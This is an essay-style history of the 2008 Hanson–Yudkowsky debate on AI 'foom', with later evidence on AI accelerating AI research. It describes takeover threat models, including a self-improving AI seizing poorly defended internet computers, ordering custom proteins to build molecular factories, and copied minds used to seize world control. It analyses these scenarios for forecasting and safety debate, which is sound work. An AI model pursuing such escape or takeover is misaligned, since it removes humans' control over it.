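# The 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on AI "foom" and how it led to the dispute over takeoff speeds

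## The 2008 debate and the questions it raised

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate was a long exchange of blog posts, most of them from November and December 2008, about what happens once an artificial intelligence (AI) can design AI. Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who had earlier worked for nine years as a computer researcher. Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI theorist and a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). At the time the two shared a blog, Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought there was a serious chance that a single AI would improve itself so fast that it outgrew the rest of the world. Hanson thought this very unlikely and expected the gains from machine intelligence to spread over many firms and countries, much as the gains from industry had.

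Hanson and Yudkowsky were debating an older idea. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person would also be better than any person at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and so on, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a short exchange in which Yudkowsky protested that he was getting too much credit for Good's idea. Hanson replied that earlier accounts had been "pretty hand-wavy" compared with the detail economists usually work out when they argue about growth, and that he wanted the best version so that he could criticise it. Good's argument leaves open whether each round of redesign would take an hour or ten years, whether each new machine would be slightly or much better than the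 last, and whether the machines would belong to one owner or thousands.

Some terms come from this debate or became standard through it. *Recursive self-improvement* is Good's loop, in which an AI's work on AI design makes it better at further work on AI design. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Foom* is a very fast rise of one AI system from modest ability to far beyond human ability, driven by self-improvement. Yudkowsky also called this a "hard takeoff". People used "foom" loosely even then. The foreword to the collected debate defines it as AIs improving their own capabilities very quickly, without requiring that only one AI do so, and Hanson titled a post about computer copies of human brains "Emulations Go Foom".

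### From the blog to the book

The argument began in June 2008, when Hanson posted on the long history of economic growth and what it implied about the next big change. On 23 June Yudkowsky answered with what he called a "down payment" on his views. Hanson replied the same day, complaining among other things that Yudkowsky had a theory about overall growth rates but had so far offered nothing on "transition inequality", meaning how unevenly the gains from a new technology are spread. When the two met at a conference in Oxford, Hanson proposed checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted the growth curves on record. Yudkowsky later admitted that this had never occurred to him, and that it seemed like something only an economist would try.

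The main series of posts began on 12 November. Hanson asked his readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that plans to use each of a set of tools to improve the others, keep the results to itself, and one day emerge suddenly to dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance. About fifty posts followed in less than five weeks. Carl Shulman wrote two guest posts on brain emulation, and the economist James Miller wrote one, "Billion Dollar Bots".

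On 29 June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question in person at Jane Street, a trading firm in New York. The motion was that "intelligence-explosion first movers will soon dominate a larger fraction of the future world" than the first movers of the farming and industrial revolutions had. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against, and the audience voted before and after. Yudkowsky described a small team that adds a few deep insights of its own to the published science and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. He called this scenario "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. Hanson compared it to Captain Nemo inventing a whole submarine technology with a handful of helpers. He accepted that Yudkowsky might be right, and said he disagreed only with how likely people thought it was.

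Hanson and Yudkowsky both found it awkward that they still disagreed. They knew Robert Aumann's theorem that two rational people with the same prior beliefs cannot hold different estimates once those estimates are common knowledge between them. Yudkowsky told the Jane Street audience that the situation was "really quite embarrassing". The statistician Olle Häggström was less troubled in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013), because the theorem requires the same prior beliefs and nobody has shown which prior beliefs are correct.

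MIRI published the exchange in 2013 as a free ebook of about 730 pages. It has 62 chapters, includes selected comments by the two men under the posts, and places the June exchange in the middle of the November one, where it fits the argument better. (The book's dates need some care, since it dates "AI Go Foom" 10 November but that post quotes one from 18 November.) After the posts, the book includes a transcript of the Jane Street debate, a summary and analysis by Kaj Sotala, and a technical report by Yudkowsky, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. According to LessWrong, the site to which Yudkowsky had by then moved his writing, Luke Muehlhauser asked Sotala for the summary in spring 2012 and a draft was ready that November. In a review of the book, Häggström judged the summary fair but thought it added little, and recommended the technical report. Häggström leaned towards Yudkowsky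 through most of the book, but answered "I don't know" to the question of who was right.

### How fast, how local, how abrupt

On 18 November 2008 Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky disagreed most about the chance that "a single hand-coded version" of machine intelligence would "suddenly and without warning change from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful". He put that chance below 1 percent and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

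That sentence contains at least three claims: one system ends up ahead of everything else, its rise takes little time, and the rise is a surprise because the system was feeble just before. The figures of 1 and 10 percent are for all three together. Someone could be nearly certain that AI will bring very fast growth and still agree with Hanson's number because they doubt that one system would get all of that growth.

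Growth can be fast without being local or abrupt. Suppose that a thousand firms each own a thousandth of the world's machine minds, and that they copy and trade with one another so freely that they all grow at the same rate. If the economy doubles every month, after a year it is about four thousand times its former size (2¹² = 4,096), and each firm still owns its thousandth. Growth has been extremely fast but not at all local. Whether it was abrupt depends on the years before. If the doubling time had first fallen from twenty years to five, and then to one, and had stayed at each level long enough for a full doubling, people would have had years of warning and a much richer economy in which to prepare. If it had fallen from twenty years to one month in a single step, they would have had no warning from earlier growth.

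For a while, Hanson and Yudkowsky were discussing different claims about speed. Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean that an AI might go from unimportant to world-beating in about a week. Yudkowsky answered that it might well take years to push an AI up to the critical point, before the fast part began, and that his argument would still hold if the foom lasted two years. He measured time in processor steps, and considered even the range from a week to a century narrow. A processor running at two billion cycles a second gets through about 10¹⁵ steps in a week, 10¹⁷ in two years and 10¹⁹ in a century.

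Hanson objected that if the AI's rise took two years and it became visible after one, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that they were still talking about a *local* foom, and that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of". I think most readers would say Hanson had the better argument, at least about how speed and locality are connected. The longer the rise takes, the more time rivals have to notice, copy or attack it, which makes it harder to keep the gains in one place.

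On 16 November, Hanson published a post on locality that listed factors deciding how far the leader in a technology race finishes ahead of its rivals, such as how easily rivals can learn from leaks and how much firms depend on one another for parts. He titled it "Friendliness Factors". Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to describe an AI whose final values are good for people, and he objected that the title should have been "Local vs. Global Takeoff", since an AI could be stronger than every rival and still treat people well. After Hanson reworded the sentence at issue, Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and suggested more, but the two still disagreed about how those factors would turn out for AI.

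Hanson and Yudkowsky gave less separate attention to how abrupt the change would be. Hanson expected abrupt change. He thought long stretches of steady growth had ended, a few times in history, in a jump to a much faster rate that came "with little warning", and he expected another such jump to take a few years at most. But he doubted that one small project would make the jump alone.

### How much they agreed on

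Hanson's post of 18 November also listed points on which he and Yudkowsky seemed to agree. Machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk. It would more likely than not arrive within a century, although progress up to 2008 gave no strong reason to expect it in the next few decades. It might be written by hand by programmers, or it might come from brain emulation, which means copying a particular human brain onto a computer. Hanson thought emulation would probably come first and Yudkowsky thought hand-coding would, but Hanson called this a modest difference. Some people should already be working on how to make such machines friendly. The two also seemed to agree that long historical trends are suggestive but weak evidence, that mathematics and deep insight can beat trend-fitting and crude analogy, and that the silly things many people say on the subject are no reason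 to believe the opposite.

They also agreed that growth could become enormously faster. Hanson, though the sceptic in the debate, estimated that after the next jump the world economy would double every week to every month. At growth of 3 or 4 percent a year, doubling takes about twenty years. In June 2008 Yudkowsky objected, in part, that monthly doubling was too slow for an AI that rewrites itself and too fast for a lesser invention, such as a series of drugs that each added five IQ points. He guessed that the drugs would lead to a doubling time of about seven years. Hanson was unsure of his own estimate and gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the historical pattern would not continue.

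Yudkowsky told the Jane Street audience that an intelligence explosion needs only enough progress, at whatever pace, to produce the first capable AI, so his case did not depend on the popular claim that technology is always accelerating. He said he had no strong opinion on that claim. Hanson approved of Yudkowsky's working on the danger, but worried that if too many people overestimated the chance of a foom, they would neglect other important futures.

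The two men set out their conclusions on 10 and 11 December. Hanson held that the case for a foom had little substance and required growth far beyond what most AI researchers, growth economists or historical precedents would suggest. He gave more weight to futures in which many parties build machine minds and share in the gains. Yudkowsky held that once an AI reaches a certain point, it can make strong, sustained improvements to itself, and its abilities then increase vastly. He expected this to happen inside one project and, by default, to produce an AI without friendly values.

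Hanson wrote another post on the subject in 2014. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published *Takeoff speeds*, an essay that shifted much of the dispute from whether takeoff would be local to how abrupt it would be. In a sponsor's notice on a September 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast (Patel, 2026, *Noam Brown*), Jane Street announced that it would revisit the question in San Francisco in October, with a panel of Daniel Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil, Ryan Greenblatt and Jaime Sevilla, hosted by Ron Minsky. If the panel went ahead, no public account of it seems to have appeared by early December. Erdil and Kokotajlo did discuss the question with Patel in late November (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50 percent, that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human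 expert before 2029. Eleven days earlier, Christiano, whose essay had argued for a slow takeoff, had told Patel that without a slowdown there was a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

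## Yudkowsky's case for one self-improving AI pulling far ahead

Yudkowsky began by defining a mind's power as its ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities, which he called *optimization power*. Planning means hitting a target among possible futures, and invention means hitting one among possible designs. In his example, almost no random arrangement of a car's parts could carry a passenger, so a working car is a tiny target among all the arrangements. A cat is a tiny target too, and natural selection produced cats without any thought. Yudkowsky could therefore treat evolution and human thinking as two processes of the same kind, and ask how an AI would differ from both.

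### A fixed process of improvement

In his June 2008 post "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion", which he and Hanson reprinted, Yudkowsky distinguished the process that makes improvements from the things it improves. He applied this distinction to the whole history of life. Natural selection produced dinosaurs, butterflies and cats, but its procedure hardly changed. Genes mutate, organisms reproduce, and some leave more descendants than others. Genes seldom alter how selection works. Sex was an exception because it let selection combine useful mutations from different parents. Yudkowsky thought such rare changes separate the epochs of life on Earth.

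He saw the same pattern in human history. Each discovery made others easier, so technology improved faster and faster, but the people making the discoveries had much the same brains as the first farmers. Writing and science did improve thinking itself, but Yudkowsky considered their effect shallow compared with that of the brain's design. He argued that telling a chimpanzee to test its ideas by experiment would not help it, because it lacks the brain to follow the advice.

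An AI that can rewrite its own source code removes this limit. The laws of physics stay fixed, but they don't design anything. If the AI finds a better way to search for designs, it uses that method in later searches, including searches for better search methods. In "Cascades, Cycles, Insight" and "Recursion, Magic", Yudkowsky distinguished this from more familiar kinds of feedback, and he reserved the word "recursion" for loops that change the designer. When engineers use computers to design chips for better computers, that is also a loop, but the engineers' brains stay the same.

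A program needs more than the ability to modify itself to keep improving. An optimising compiler makes other programs run faster, and a programmer can run it on its own code to get a faster compiler. Running the faster compiler on the same code produces the same program again, because it works more quickly but applies the same optimisations. Eurisko, an AI program of the early 1980s that could revise its own rules of thumb, also stopped making progress. Yudkowsky thought his theory had to explain such cases, and he expected a weak AI to make no real progress in improving its own code. He told Hanson that the growth curve would be "either flat (below a certain threshold) or FOOM (above that threshold)". In "Recursive Self-Improvement" he added that a gentle takeoff would need returns that diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

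### How much depends on the returns

A toy equation, which is not Yudkowsky's, helps test that claim. Let A be an AI's ability, starting at A = 1, and let it grow at the rate dA/dt = A^r. The exponent r describes how much current ability helps the AI gain more. At r = 0 it does not help at all, and ability grows linearly, as if an outsider of fixed ability were doing all the improving.

| r | A at t = 1 | A at t = 2 | Later |
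|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4 | keeps growing, at a falling percentage rate |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | grows exponentially |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 9.3 | diverges at t = 10 |
| 2 | diverges | – | – |

Since no real machine becomes infinitely capable, "diverges" means that growth keeps speeding up until something outside the equation, such as a shortage of chips, slows it down.

The outcome depends on r, and the row for r = 1.1 presents a difficulty for Yudkowsky. At t = 2 that AI is only modestly ahead of ordinary exponential growth, and it does not diverge to infinity until t = 10. Growth can therefore fall between flat and explosive, and Yudkowsky needs a reason to think that r will not land in that middle range.

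Yudkowsky compared a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow at constant speed with a wheelbarrow whose speed is proportional to the distance it has already gone. This feedback turns linear growth into exponential growth. Computer chips were already improving exponentially while the engineers' brains stayed the same, so he thought it would be very odd if progress were still merely exponential once the improving computers did the research. This is a fair argument that progress would speed up, but it gives less support for any particular size of speedup, because the chip industry kept hiring more engineers and spending more money, so the effort behind the earlier progress was growing too.

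By 2013 Yudkowsky regarded this as an open problem in economics. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), he called the central quantity *returns on cognitive reinvestment*, meaning how much extra ability an AI gains by spending its present ability on better algorithms, faster processors or more of them. He explained it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. It levels off if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor ran at k = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes.

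The reactor's output took as long as two minutes to double because 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the same k had applied to the prompt neutrons alone, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as how much it returns. An AI that must wait for a new chip factory before its next improvement is like the reactor with its late neutrons. One that can rewrite its software, or buy or steal time on existing computers, can complete each round much faster.

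Yudkowsky described three cases. If k is below 1, each gain is so much harder to achieve than the last that self-improvement stops, and even millions of machine geniuses accomplish little more than one. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, which he took to be roughly Hanson's view. If k is well above 1 and the rounds of improvement are short, the first AI to reach that point rapidly improves itself with whatever software and hardware it can reach. It then solves the problem of predicting protein structures, orders custom proteins from laboratories by email, and uses them to build molecular factories.

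### From chimpanzees to people

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns came from human ancestry. The ancestors of chimpanzees and humans split several million years ago, and natural selection continued to work slowly on both lines. If each step up in intelligence had required ten times as much selection as the one before, the passage from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken ten times as long as the passage from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. It did not, yet the resulting difference in practical ability was enormous, since humans build nuclear reactors and chimpanzees don't even build huts. Yudkowsky argued that if an unintelligent process achieved this much through steady effort, an intelligent designer that becomes more capable as it works should achieve more.

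Yudkowsky called this version "incredibly oversimplified", though he thought a fuller analysis led to about the same place. The argument is decent evidence against the fizzle, at least up to the human level, but weaker evidence for an explosion. If steady effort yields steady gains, and an AI's effort grows in proportion to its ability, then r is about 1, which means exponential growth. For r to be well above 1, either the gains from steady effort must grow or effort must rise faster than ability. Nobody has a scale of intelligence that could test these assumptions. Humans also owe much of their advantage over chimpanzees to language and stored knowledge, and Christiano later argued that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for the skills in question.

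In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky gave reasons to expect a jump in AI ability even without recursive self-improvement. Transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire. A program can spread to more machines as soon as it gets access to them, whereas evolution had to fit a larger brain through the birth canal. A single design insight may make a whole class of problems easy. He saw no reason why an AI making such gains should pause near the human level, which matters to people but may not be special among possible minds.

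### Why the gains would stay in one place

Fast growth does not by itself make one project the winner. In the toy equation, the effect of a head start depends on r. Suppose two identical projects start 0.1 units of time apart and share nothing. With r = 1, the leader stays 11 percent ahead. With r = 0.5, the lead shrinks to about 5 percent by t = 2. With r = 2, the leader is twice as capable as its rival at t = 0.9 and eleven times as capable at t = 0.99. Explosive returns therefore make a small lead huge, provided that the follower cannot copy the leader.

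Yudkowsky therefore had to explain why copying would fail. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" he pointed out that people can trade ideas because they share a language and nearly the same brain. AI projects in 2008 had no common format for what their programs had learned, and a change that helped one program might be useless to another with a different design. In his comments on Hanson's list of race factors, he added that AI projects with different values would be less likely to cooperate than Douglas Engelbart was to share the mouse with fellow scientists. Hanson had offered Engelbart, a computing pioneer, as a test case. Yudkowsky also said that an AI that took over the poorly defended computers on the internet could then hold them against other AIs. He gave most weight to how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input, which he thought was why human brains had taken over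 the world and Engelbart's laboratory had not.

The point about incompatible designs has held up least well. The leading AI companies now train broadly similar neural networks, and researchers who move between companies take practical knowledge with them. The point about speed is harder to judge because it concerns a stage that no project is known to have reached.

### Hanson's test against history

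Hanson replied to the June post with "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism". He said that the economists' accounts of innovation he used had been through decades of scrutiny, while Yudkowsky was relying on a new, untested theory. To test it, Hanson reasoned that if changes to the process of improvement matter most, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with the start of natural selection and of human culture, and smaller ones with cells, sex, writing and science.

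Hanson thought the record of past changes fitted Yudkowsky's theory badly. One list of the main events in the fossil record has five entries, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago, and Hanson thought perhaps two of them were changes of the right kind. The arrival of humans, farming and industry had raised growth rates by similar amounts, whereas Yudkowsky's theory seemed to require the first jump to be much the biggest. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve farming. Hanson thought farming began when people knew enough about plants and animals to stay in one place. He credited networks of specialists with the rise of industry, since scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without much effect. He concluded that an AI may have full power to change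 its own design but lack the wisdom to change it usefully.

Yudkowsky replied that he had not been thinking of farming when he wrote the post, and that Hanson had read too much into it. If pressed, he would say that farming mattered because it fed many more brains, and because its surpluses supported cities and specialists, who then invented writing. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future change of this kind to cause a speed-up if past ones had not caused the known speed-ups.

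Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer in November, in "Observing Optimization". He said he was trying to measure how fast useful information accumulates, and that counts of people or goods are a poor guide to it. He imagined a new breed of wolf that burns 10 percent more energy a day and hunts 20 percent better. The new breed replaces the old one, but the prey has not increased, so the land can support fewer wolves, and a historian counting them would conclude that things had got worse.

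The wolf example shows that growth figures can miss real improvements in design. But Yudkowsky's theory was still about a quantity that nobody had measured, while Hanson had at least found something to check. Yudkowsky is still right on the simpler point that people have never been able to redesign their own brains, so the growth record contains no example of what would happen if they could.

### What has happened to the recursion claim

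Yudkowsky later said that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, had scaled up and generalised earlier than in the picture he argued for in 2008, where an AI reached broad ability through deep insights and work on its own code. Instead, companies trained bigger networks on more data, with people in charge of the process, and got systems that could write essays and software. Other abilities also arrived in a different order from the one he had described. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised tool, largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, long before any AI could carry out the rest of the 2013 scenario. Recursive self-improvement therefore turned out not to be necessary for broadly capable AI. Whether it later becomes the main driver of progress is a separate question, on which there have been some measurements since 2026.

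Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 of these models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

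A self-improving process would produce a drop in loss like this one, but so would several more ordinary causes. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, and that the drop came from applying two years of ordinary human research all at once, along with computing power that was already available. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss although they are almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later stages of training, so a model's abilities can improve greatly with little change in loss. Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky, who commented on the graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

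Linking a speed-up to recursion requires measuring how much of the work AI is doing. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure this at Anthropic between August and October 2026 by interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on models, staff and computing power. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the speed-up. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different analyses, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models.

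Outsiders cannot check the most important step, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's team found most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, nostalgebraist (2024) responded to METR's report by pointing out that OpenAI's progress had doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, so perhaps the company was getting the same one-off gain a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this explanation some support, since it traced an earlier acceleration on three of four measures to reasoning models. METR also thought that causes other than AI had probably mattered in late 2025.

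Even so, AI very likely now contributes something to the pace of AI research, though it is less clear whether the loop is strong enough to keep itself going. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's figure. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so doubling the overall pace means finding them perhaps two to three times as fast. This takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of the work, so a two- to threefold gain takes four to nine times as much work. Cotra raised this to about ten times, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally reported about a twelvefold gain.

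Cotra thought the speed-up could compound very quickly. Others doubt it because, by the same arithmetic, something like ten times the work brought only twice the progress. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He argued that returns diminish sharply and that maintaining the pace takes exponentially more resources. Writing in September, he also cited the absence of any sign of acceleration, but that reason looks much weaker after METR's report.

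The need for computing power to run experiments is the most plausible limit on how fast AI could improve itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reasoned that if computing power were an extreme bottleneck, extra research work would hardly have helped Anthropic, yet it seems to have helped a good deal. The figures do not rule out a milder bottleneck that stops the speed-up at several times today's pace. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) adds that some advances, including the transformer design behind current language models, help only at large scale, so automated researchers without the computing power for large experiments might miss them. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, was more hopeful about automation because loss on unseen text gives automated researchers a clear score to improve.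 Davidson became moderately more confident in an intelligence explosion but still thought it could go either way.

In the toy equation, these measurements make an r close to zero hard to believe. They do not show that r is above 1, because staff and computing power were also growing, and that growth alone can change the shape of the curve.

They are even less informative about locality. A company's loss curve records how fast that company is moving, and Yudkowsky's claim was about the gap between the leader and everyone else once AI does the research. The little evidence on that gap so far does not favour a runaway leader. By nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI sped up first and led for a while, and then Anthropic caught up. Kaplan (2026) has since published Anthropic's loss curve too, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but two falling curves cannot show how much either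 company learned from the other. Anthropic's explanation for its redactions may be more informative. It said it was removing information that could speed up other developers, so it evidently believes that rivals could use what it knows and is trying to keep it from them.

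## Hanson's case for shared growth from many small contributions

Hanson also expected explosive growth, but across the whole economy. He based this on the record of human growth over two million years, which he presented in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a June 2008 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He divided that record into *growth modes*, long eras in which population or output doubles at a roughly steady pace.

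### The growth record

| Growth mode | Began | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 2 million years ago | about 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | about 10,000 years ago | about 900 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | a few centuries ago | about 15 years | about 60-fold |

Hanson based the first doubling time on population, estimating that some 10,000 protohumans became about 4 million modern humans in 2 million years, which is fewer than nine doublings. Farming and industry each took over in less time than one doubling under the previous mode of growth. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, adds that roughly similar numbers of people have lived in each era.

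Another jump of the same size would multiply the growth rate by 60 to 250. Hanson based his estimate of a doubling every week to every month on this, but his own figures give slower growth. A 15-year doubling time divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 it is about three weeks. Even if the economy doubled only every three months, it would be sixteen times larger after a year.

Hanson was less definite about the date. The foragers' economy doubled nine times and the farmers' seven times, and the industrial economy had doubled ten times by 2008, so the next jump might already be due. Animal brains doubled in size sixteen times before humans appeared, and that comparison suggests a date of about 2075. Hanson knew that two well-documented jumps are thin evidence for a pattern. He complained on Overcoming Bias that the magazine's opening was too bold because it presented him as expecting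 a dramatic break, when he had written in his last draft only that one "may follow".

In the same article, Hanson explained why he thought growth came from all parts of the economy at once. A tractor has thousands of parts, and a spectacular improvement in one part usually improves the tractor only a little. Most small improvements come from the people who build and use a thing rather than from research laboratories. The world economy has more interacting parts than anything else people have made, so it should improve most smoothly. Hanson noted that no single technology had visibly changed world growth between 1950 and 2003. Even radical nanotechnology would mostly cut the cost of equipment for manufacturing, which was less than a tenth of the American economy.

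Human labour was the exception, because wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. If machines could do most mental work as well as people, firms could make new workers far faster than parents and schools can. Those workers would get cheaper as computers did, and heavier use of computers would make computers improve faster. This would not require a machine cleverer than a person. Hanson expected the gains to spread across many firms and owners, but not equally to everyone. He thought wages might fall too low to live on, while the wealth of those who owned land, machines and businesses grew about as fast as the economy.

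### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

If improvements come from everywhere, a firm that works alone should fall behind. UberTool, the imaginary company in Hanson's first November post, plans to get ahead by working alone. It uses tool A to improve tool B, B to improve C, and C to improve A, and keeps the results to itself. Hanson accepted that such loops exist and that short, tight ones can produce bursts of progress. But he thought the bursts usually run out, and he counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the world's growth rate.

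The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart's laboratory. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. He had never talked of taking over the world, but he had foreseen what computers, the most powerful invention of the century, would be good for. Even so, his team did not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

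Yudkowsky replied in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive" that Engelbart's self-improvement loop had been too weak. If Engelbart expected cutting and pasting to make writers 20 percent more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their labour went into struggling with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2 percent. The rest of the labour happens in parts of the brain that software cannot reach. Engelbart's team also depended on outsiders for its chips and electricity. If a team creates only 1 percent of the progress it uses, becoming 50 percent better at creating it adds only half a percent to the total. Yudkowsky thought the outcome would differ if UberTool were itself a mind and could increasingly take over the thinking that outsiders were doing.

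This explains Engelbart's failure well, but Yudkowsky also concedes a good deal to Hanson by accepting that a project cannot pull far ahead while most of its progress comes from elsewhere. The two men therefore disagreed about whether one project could ever produce enough of its own progress to do so.

### How far a winner pulls ahead

In "Friendliness Factors" Hanson generalised the question to races between firms in any industry. The leader's margin narrows when information leaks, because rivals copy what works, and shared standards make the leaked information easier to use. It also narrows when firms need parts from one another, because some of the winner's gains go to its suppliers. The margin widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices, which Hanson called "lumpy design".

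A toy calculation, which is not Hanson's, shows how much lumpiness can matter. Suppose a product earns up to 100 points for good design choices, and every firm gets each choice right half the time. With four choices worth 25 points each, the average score is 50 with a standard deviation of 25, and one firm in sixteen gets a perfect 100. With 10,000 choices worth a hundredth of a point each, the average is still 50, but the standard deviation is half a point, so luck leaves the firms with nearly equal scores.

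Differences in skill do not average out over many choices. A firm with a 60 percent chance of getting each of the 10,000 choices right will get very close to 60 percent of them right every time. If an AI is better than people at making design choices, dividing the work into thousands of small steps will not hold it back, and may even make it more certain to win. Small contributions imply many contributors only if no single contributor can make most of them. Hanson had good historical grounds for thinking that nobody could, but all the contributors in that history were human.

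Hanson used leaks of innovations to explain why some past winners gained far larger leads than others. One form of life eliminated all trace of any others on Earth, and humans left chimpanzees far behind, because useful innovations could hardly pass between groups. Farmers and industrialists could copy their neighbours, so their leads were much smaller. Since the historical record includes both outcomes, Hanson's case against a single dominant AI depends mainly on AI projects being as leaky as farms and factories.

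### Cyc, cities and copied brains

Whether AI is lumpy also depends on where ability comes from. One team might discover a better architecture, the general design of a mind, and leap ahead of everyone else. Content, the facts and skills a mind has accumulated, is harder to get all at once. Hanson thought content mattered more. He was following Douglas Lenat, who had written Eurisko and concluded after it stalled that AI programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. In Lenat's next project, Cyc, people were to enter common-sense knowledge by hand until the system knew enough to read and learn for itself.

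In "I Heart Cyc" Hanson praised the size and scope of the knowledge Lenat's team had collected. He expected serious AI projects to import it, whatever architecture they used, and added that a foom based on architecture becomes less plausible if architecture is overrated. Yudkowsky answered that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He argued that if someone replaced every English name in the chess computer Deep Blue with a random symbol, it would play just as well, but Cyc would retain little beyond counting and some simple logic. Hanson objected that this was a poor test of the kind of knowledge conversation needs, because replacing every word a person spoke or heard with a random symbol would also destroy that person's ability to converse.

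Hanson's 2010 post "Is the City-ularity Near?" compares minds to cities, using New York as its example. It cites an estimate that land in and around the city was worth $28 trillion in 2006, mostly because of the people there and how they deal with one another. Hanson wrote that nobody fully understands why the city works so well, yet nobody worries that a group with a brilliant theory of cities will design a vastly better one and use the profits to conquer the world. He thought minds, like cities, have too many interdependent parts for anyone to redesign them all at once. In "Shared AI Wins", he argued that new technologies tend to start in many incompatible styles and then settle on one, after which those who pool their improvements should beat those who work alone.

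Brain emulation suited this view because it copies a mind's content without requiring anyone to understand it. Engineers would scan a brain finely enough to record every part of every neuron, model how each type of part turns inputs into outputs, and run the model on a computer. Hanson guessed in 2008 that this was two to six decades away. The first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. He expected dozens of groups to try once an attempt with a 1 percent chance of success cost under a billion dollars. He could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he thought rivals would soon copy the first success and the leader would be little more than a year ahead.

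Carl Shulman raised what is probably the best objection to this scenario. The leader could scan the brains of a few loyal experts and run millions of copies, all starting with the same aims. This workforce would be more united than any company or army has been, and a government might use it to take control of the world. Hanson replied that twins fight and ideologues split into factions, so he doubted that early copies would cooperate well enough to support a strong cartel, though he admitted that a rich Stalin running such a project was a troubling prospect. Anyone who can run many copies of one capable AI, even one not based on a brain scan, gets much of the same advantage, including some protection against leaks, since copies don't leave to join a competitor.

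### What AI should be compared with

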